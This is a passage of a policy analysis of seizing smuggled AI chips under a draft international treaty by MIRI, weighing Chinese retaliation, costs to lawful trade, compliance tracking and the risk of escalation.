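The states that would have to seize the chips are more vulnerable to Chinese pressure than the United States is. South Korea's two big memory makers have factories in China, Singapore and Malaysia depend heavily on Chinese trade, and Taiwan faces a military threat. China could also restrict exports that the coalition needs, as it did with rare earths in 2025. Reselling the seized chips would cover a port's costs but not the larger losses that China could impose.

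Malaysia would be under pressure from both China and the United States, which has threatened to penalise countries that tolerate evasion. It might respond by enforcing its permit rule just enough to satisfy Washington. A promise by the other members to share the cost of Chinese retaliation would probably win more cooperation from Malaysian officials than another threat, but it would be expensive, and Malaysia might not believe it.

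MIRI's draft tells parties not to take reprisals for Protective Actions. This could restrain China as a member, but not as the target.

### The cost to lawful trade

The controls would cover a small share of the chips traded. Belfield cites an estimate that the best AI chips are less than 1 in 400,000 of all chips. But they are so valuable that even short delays are expensive. If officials held a $120 million shipment for two weeks because of a mistaken tip, and the chips lost 30% of their value in a year, the owner would lose about $1.4 million in value and two weeks' use of the chips. MIRI's 14-day notice requirement would add to the burden because it also applies to transfers within a country.

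Better tracking might reduce mistakes. The Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* argues that tracking chips after export would let officials target violators without penalising companies that obey the rules. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that many buyers would welcome chips that could prove compliance with licence terms. There are signs of demand for something similar. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) notes that G42, a technology company in the UAE, has announced an assurance scheme for American AI infrastructure.

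This reply is fairly persuasive for large cloud companies, which expect audits and can plan their purchases months ahead. It is weaker for a university or a start-up that buys two servers from a reseller and has nobody to handle the paperwork. The coalition could give small buyers a simpler procedure, but smugglers already split their orders to look like small buyers.

### Escalation

Forcing down a Chinese cargo plane might start a war, which is unlikely if Singapore instead holds the crate at Changi Airport. The US Navy declined to board the MV Light by force in 2011, when the risk was a conflict with North Korea, and governments would be at least as careful with China.

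MIRI's draft justifies Protective Actions partly as self-defence, and says that superintelligence may require states to act pre-emptively. This argument is even weaker for chips than for centrifuge parts, because most of the possible uses of chips are harmless. Parties to the treaty could agree not to treat a seizure as aggression, but a country outside the treaty would still be free to do so.

Supporters can answer that the alternatives are worse. If a prohibited project gets its chips, MIRI's draft and *Superintelligence Strategy* both contemplate attacks on the data centre, and stopping a delivery is much safer than bombing a building. That is a good argument if the seizure ends the project, but if some of the chips have already arrived, the seizure may only prompt the owners to hide them better.

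The draft makes this harder by listing interdiction among its last resorts, after sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council, even though a shipment may be within reach for only a few hours. It makes an exception for urgent cases, but a government would still have to invoke Article XII, which also permits air strikes, just to inspect a shipment. It would be simpler to treat a seizure in port as ordinary customs work under the rule on transfers and reserve Article XII for cases that require force.
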